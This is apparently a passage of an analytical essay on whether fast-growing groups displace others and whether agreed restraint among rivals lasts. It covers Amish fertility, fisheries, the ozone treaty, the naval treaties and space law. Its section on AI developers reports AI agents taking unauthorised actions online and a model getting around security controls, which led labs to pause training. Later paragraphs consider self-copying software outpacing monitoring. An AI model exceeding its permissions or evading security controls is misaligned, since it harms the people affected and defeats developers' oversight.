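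Experience so far favours Arenberg and colleagues. According to *Amish fertility in the United States*, American fertility fell from slightly over 2 children per woman in 2007 to around 1.66. Selection as strong as Collins and Page assume would have added nearly 0.2 over the same period, so the influences lowering it must have been several times stronger. Collins and Page accept that new ways of life could hold fertility down. A model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, reviewed in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, suggests that low fertility can last only if such ways of life keep appearing. They have appeared regularly for over a century, but nobody knows whether they will continue to.

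Selection might also grow stronger. The economist Tom Vogl finds that the link between parents' and children's fertility strengthens as fertility approaches replacement, which counteracts further decline. Hanson is doubtful. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that no recovery of this kind appeared during the many centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined.

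The two papers disagree about total population, though, and displacement concerns shares. A group can take over a shrinking population, and in the example above the high-fertility group settles at about three quarters of the total. What limits its share is the number of children who leave. If nobody joins the group from outside and leavers have as many children as everyone else, its share levels off at

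(pF − G)/(F − G),

where G is everyone else's number of daughters per woman. With G at about 0.76, the Amish would level off at 80% of the population if retention stayed at 85%, and at about a third if it fell to 50%. Retention seems to vary enough for this to matter. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6% of children leave the most traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. If these figures are right and all the groups have equally large families, the strictest will gradually become most of the Amish, and overall retention will rise.

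### Comparing the gaps

| Displacement | Period | Growth gap a year | What became of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers across Europe | 6500–4000 BC | 0.4% | Lasted until few foragers were left |
| Farmers at the frontier | About 600 years in each place | 1.6% | Closed as land filled up |
| Britain's share of world output | 1820–1870 | 1.2% | Reversed by imitation |
| Britain's share of manufacturing | 1750–1880 | 2.1% | Reversed by imitation |
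| Amish share of the US population | 1900–2025 | 2.3% | Still open |
| Haredi share of Israel's population | 2025–2065, projected | 2.7% | Still open |

With gaps of this size, a group that started with 0.1% of all resources would need between 260 and 1,700 years to reach half. That is sooner than most of Hanson's argument requires and much later than the fast timetables. Of the past displacements, only the spread of farming came close to completion. Since 1900, the Amish have gained as much in log-odds as a country that went from 1% to 15% of world output, but they are still only about 0.12% of Americans.

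These are also cases that people noticed because something grew, which makes lasting gaps look more common than they are. The table omits the many sects and firms that grew quickly for a few decades and then faded, so it isn't a reliable guide to how often gaps close.

Copied minds would differ from all of these groups in the length of a generation. Farmers at the frontier gained about 0.4 in log-odds per generation and the Amish gain about 0.65, so either group would need 10 to 20 generations to grow from 0.1% of the population to half. If copied minds had the same advantage per generation and a generation took a month, they would do this in less than two years. Sorting the better copies from the worse would probably take longer than that, and a shortage of computers could limit their growth as land limited the farmers'.

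Defection might matter less for copied minds, because an exact copy starts with its original's values. But imitation might matter more, since Slater had to memorise his machines and cross an ocean, whereas a rival that stole software could run it the same day. We can't tell from past cases which effect would be larger, but they give us reason to compare how fast the leader grows with how fast others learn to copy it. A growth advantage of 50% a year that lasts only six months gains the leader less than Britain gained between 1820 and 1870.

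### Telling a lasting gap from a temporary one

A long record of past growth can reveal a gap between two groups' growth rates, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap will last. If the yearly difference between the rates varies randomly by about two percentage points, it takes roughly 16 years of data to distinguish an average gap of one percentage point from no gap. Yet Britain's gap was positive for more than three centuries before it reversed. On a plot of log-odds against time, the line would bend only once the gap had started to close.

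It is better to measure what produces the gap. For a religious group, this means following everyone born into it, including those who leave, and counting the children each of them has. Many surveys can't do this. American census surveys don't ask about religion, so *Ultra-Orthodox fertility and marriage in the United States* (Stone 2023) looks at people who speak Yiddish or Hebrew. This method can show how many children current speakers have, but it misses people who leave and raise families in English.

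Changes in how members live would also give early warning. Rising land prices push Amish families out of farming and into wage work, where children add less to the household's income. If those families have as many children as farming families and keep as many in the church, the gap probably doesn't depend on cheap land. Shetler and Anderson find that Amish fertility already varies with place and religious identity in complicated ways, so a single Amish average could hide a difference between farming and wage-earning families.

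For countries and companies, the most informative measurement is probably how long rivals take to match each new advance. If that time is getting shorter, they are likely to catch up. Britain's advantage came from techniques that others could learn. A lead could last a very long time, though, if others could copy it but refuse because of what they would have to give up, as with the Amish, whose advantage comes from commitments that outsiders can see but don't want.

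## Whether agreed restraint among rivals has lasted

Stone Age foragers had no way to agree on a limit to farming. Later rivals have sometimes been able to negotiate, and a few gave up an advantage that each could have taken. Their agreements differ in how early the rivals acted, what they gave up and how they caught cheats. They offer some evidence on whether competing groups could close a growth gap by agreement and keep it closed.

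### Fishing spots in Alanya

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the belief that only state control or private ownership can stop people from ruining a shared resource. One of her examples is Alanya, in southern Turkey, where about 100 people fished the coast from small boats. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file in Arizona State University's SES Library, dates the trouble to 1960, when more fishers began to crowd the best sites and intercept one another's fish. By the early 1970s, disputes sometimes turned violent, and competition for good spots was raising everyone's costs.

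Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade trying out rules before settling on the current ones. The fishers meet each September to list the named sites, which are far enough apart that no net blocks the next, and draw lots for a starting place. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, while the fish migrate west, and one site west every day until May, as the fish return. This gives every boat the same chance at the best sites. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, so each boat sat out about one day in 12.

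Cheating rarely works, because the fisher whose turn it is at a good site will almost certainly be there at dawn. The others support that fisher because they want their own turns respected, and they have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. Kaivanto (2018) argues that a lottery alone is not self-enforcing where some sites yield far more than others. In Alanya the daily rotation probably helps, since anyone with a poor site today will soon have a better one.

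Assadi cites the Alanya fishery as an example of strong multilateral coordination, saying that the fishers limited the number of licences to prevent overfishing. Ostrom's account mentions no such limit. Anyone with a licence can enter the draw for fishing spots, and the rules don't cap the catch. Alanya is therefore better evidence that rivals can share a resource than that they can agree to stop growing. The agreement isn't legally binding, and its documented history ends in 1985.

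Two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, never established effective rules and remained badly overcrowded. But some of the commons Ostrom studied have lasted for centuries, including shared pastures in Switzerland and Japan (Acheson 2011). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. This rule does limit growth, and neighbours can easily check compliance by counting cows.

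### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

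Rich countries at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Once substitutes looked practical, these countries agreed in 1990 to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries have paid more than $4 billion towards developing countries' costs. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and the parties have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls.

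Restraint cost much less than the damage it prevented. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075. It put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion, or $1.4 trillion if no other country acted. The United States, which had the largest chemical industry, would therefore have gained even from acting alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, got only about 2% of its revenue from them and was well placed to sell the replacements.

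Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A country that refused to join could still have made CFCs, but it would have lost most of its customers, and more each time another country joined.

Scientists discovered the most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly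 their earlier level. Scientists detected the breach without inspecting factories, but it took them about six years, and they could locate only part of it because most of the world is far from a suitable monitoring station.

According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the treaty. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The parties have also had to extend the treaty to some CFC substitutes because they damaged the ozone layer or warmed the climate.

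### Battleships between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. None of them could easily afford it. The navy took nearly a third of Japan's government spending in 1921. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

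The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years. Countries gave up planned ships more readily than finished ones. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, which was almost complete and which schoolchildren's donations had partly paid for. In return, the treaty let the United States keep two more new ships and Britain build two.

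The race slowed but also shifted to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so navies began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies and extended the break in battleship construction to the end of 1936. France and Italy rejected its main limits.

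A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so nobody could hide one. Its size was harder to check, and the treaties provided for no inspections. Italy, Japan and later Germany built ships heavier than they declared. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar, where British dockyard staff discovered that she was well over the limit.

Japan's withdrawal, rather than cheating, ended the treaties. Many Japanese officers thought their country needed at least 70% of American naval strength to be secure, and resented a lower ratio. A few months after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi's government signed the London treaty, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his injuries. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice the treaty's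 size limit.

Japan left the naval treaties even though it could not outbuild the United States, whose economy was several times larger and which the treaties had held back more than Japan. Once the United States began to rearm in earnest, Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, and some saw this as a reason to attack at once. A treaty that fixes each party's share can therefore fail because a slower-growing party finds its share humiliating or unsafe, even if that party would be worse off without the treaty.

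### Claims in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came much earlier in its race, with the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to it two years before anyone landed on the Moon. It forbids any country to claim territory in space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. More than 110 countries have joined.

The superpowers gave up almost nothing by agreeing in 1967 not to claim territory in space. Neither could have used land on the Moon at the time, and each gained a guarantee that the other wouldn't take it first. A secret claim would also be pointless, because other countries can't respect a claim they don't know about. No country has claimed any part of the Moon. Satellites in geostationary orbit stay over one place on the ground, and in 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the parts of that orbit above them, but other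 countries ignored the claims.

Hidden weapons are a harder test of agreed restraint. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. The United States decided this did not break the Outer Space Treaty. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

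The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify whether someone who can't own a place in space may own what they extract from it. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but anyone can keep their catch. Critics reply that mining a site until nothing useful is left amounts to taking it. The comparison with fishing seems especially weak for a small asteroid, which a company could remove entirely.

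More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles from 2020 that accepts resource extraction and allows temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations. China and Russia have not signed. Good sites may be scarce, since ice and nearly constant sunlight occur close together in only a few places near the Moon's poles. A safety zone around one of these places could keep rivals away without a formal claim. A stricter 1979 treaty declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provided for an international system to manage them, but no country that has launched its own astronauts has joined it. A UN working group is due to recommend principles in 2027.

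The 1967 agreement therefore banned territorial claims, which was easy to agree on at the time, but left open how to divide valuable resources. That gap may even favour whoever arrives first, because nobody else has a prior right to anything. In geostationary orbit, by contrast, the International Telecommunication Union allocates positions. Most go to whoever applies first, but since the 1980s it has reserved some capacity for every country, including those with no satellites.

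### AI developers

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems and names rivalry between AI developers as one cause of that selection. The developers' attempts at restraint are very recent. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. But by early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both temporarily halted some training after their AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed his company to admitting outside evaluators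 whatever its rivals did, but wrote that some joint limits on pace would be legally difficult without government support. OpenAI delayed more training that month after a model got around its security controls. On 30 November Anthropic said it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies admit such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can check neither the original date nor the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. Outside evaluators might eventually help with such checks, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have not given them the full access they promised. Amodei thinks that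 only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Whether acting early helped

| Case | When the parties acted | What restraint cost | What exposed cheating | Parties whose agreement mattered | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanya | After a decade or more of conflict | Very little, since everyone got a turn | The fisher entitled to the site | About 100 fishers | At least until 1985 |
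| CFCs | After the first damage | Moderate, then low as substitutes improved | Air samples | A few dozen countries at first, later nearly all | 39 years so far |
| Battleships | During the race | New ships and, for Japan, status | Attachés, shipyards and accidents | Five countries | About 14 years |
| Claims in space | Before anyone could use the territory | Almost nothing | The claim itself | Two countries at first | 59 years so far |
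| AI developers | During the race, after incidents | Part of a lead over rivals | Mainly the companies' own reports | At least four companies | Weeks or months |

The earliest agreement has lasted longest, but it was also among the easiest to check and required some of the smallest sacrifices. Alanya's fishers acted late and still succeeded. Early action seems to have helped mainly by reducing what the parties had to give up. The *Mutsu* is the clearest evidence, because the same countries at the same conference gave up planned ships but refused to give up this nearly finished one. Acting before people profit from a dangerous activity can also avoid a fight with them. Ostrom warns that powerful people who gain from the present situation may block any change in the rules.

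The ozone treaty's first targets were too weak to solve the problem, but they gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made stricter targets cheaper to meet. The treaty also set up regular meetings at which countries could agree to tighten it. By contrast, the Outer Space Treaty produced no comparable progress on resources. An early agreement therefore seems most useful when it makes stricter limits easier to agree to later.

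Restraint on growth would be harder to sustain than restraint in any of these cases. A company that has replaced CFCs has little reason to go back, but faster growth stays tempting as long as there is anything left to gain. One of Ostrom's models shows who would accept such a restraint. Two herders share a meadow, and each gains 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. Each would pay up to 10 to have someone enforce a limit. But a herder who cared only about having a larger share of the animals would pay nothing, because the shares are equal either way. For the same reason, power-maximizing agents might refuse a deal in a race to colonize space.

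How quickly rivals must detect cheating depends on how much faster the cheater would grow. Suppose a group with 20% of all resources secretly breaks an agreement for six years, about as long as the CFC-11 breach lasted before anyone reported it. If cheating makes the group grow 1% a year relative to everyone else, its share rises only to 21%. At 50% a year, its share reaches about 74%, and the others may no longer be able to enforce the agreement. Monitoring that is fast enough for CFCs could therefore be too slow for software that copies itself. Ostrom also lists change too fast for people to adjust their rules among the reasons that groups fail.

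### From decades to millennia

The oldest international agreement in the table is 59 years old. With a 1% annual growth advantage, a group that starts with 0.1% of the total takes 690 years to reach half. A treaty that removed this advantage for 59 years and then collapsed would delay that by only 59 years.

We also can't infer much about how long an agreement will last from a few decades of success. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every year.

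| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 39 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 96% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 90% | 37% |

The Montreal Protocol has lasted 39 years, and an agreement in any of the three rows would probably last that long. But an agreement in the first row would almost certainly fail within a thousand years, while one in the last row would probably survive. The risk of failure can also change over time. It has probably fallen for the Montreal Protocol, since most CFC factories have closed. It could rise for a limit on growth if new technology made cheating more rewarding or harder to detect.

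Lasting restraint must also cover forms of competition that nobody foresaw when it began. The Washington treaty let the United States and Japan convert four large warships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. By 1942 carriers mattered more than the battleships that the negotiators had worked to limit. An agreement meant to last for millennia would need someone with the authority to keep rewriting it, which raises many of the same worries as a world government.

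The Swiss and Japanese commons are better evidence of durability because they have lasted for centuries. But they are small, their members know one another, and a state has usually protected them from invaders. They are also the ones that survived. If 1,000 villages had adopted similar rules and each had a 1% chance of abandoning them every year, about seven would still have them after 500 years. Someone who studied only those seven might conclude that such rules almost never fail.

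### The bias in well-known successes

The same problem affects the choice of treaties. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but a list of failures would be just as easy to write. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other countries learned its full extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Soviet whalers also killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them to the international commission that set catch limits.

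A broader sample is less encouraging than the famous cases. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of international treaties in 2022 and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the main exception. Enforcement, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties work better. The sample may also be biased, since researchers can't study agreements that rivals never reached, and those probably include the ones that would have required rivals to give up the most.
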